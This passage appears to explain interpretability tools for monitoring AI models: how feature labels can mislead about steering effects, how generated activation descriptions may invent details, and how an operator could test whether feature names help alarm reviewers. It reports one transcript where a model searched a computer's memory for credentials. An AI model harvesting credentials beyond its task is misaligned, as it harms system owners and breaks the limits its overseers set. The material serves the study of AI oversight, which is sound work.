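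A correct label can also suggest the wrong effect. In another transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Reducing the feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying it also stopped the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. The same feature can therefore make a risky action more or less likely, depending on its strength.

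Anthropic trained a model to describe activations in ordinary language, and it warns that the descriptions may include invented details. It treats a concept as well supported when the descriptions mention it consistently, especially at several tokens. A fluent sentence about a single token deserves much less trust, although a reviewer may find it more convincing than a list of feature names.

An operator could test whether feature names help reviewers by showing half of them the real attributions and the other half attributions from unrelated alarms. If both groups made the same decisions in the same time, the names would not be helping. The operator would need to mix known harmful requests in with the ordinary alarms, because 2,000 random alarms would contain only about two harmful requests.
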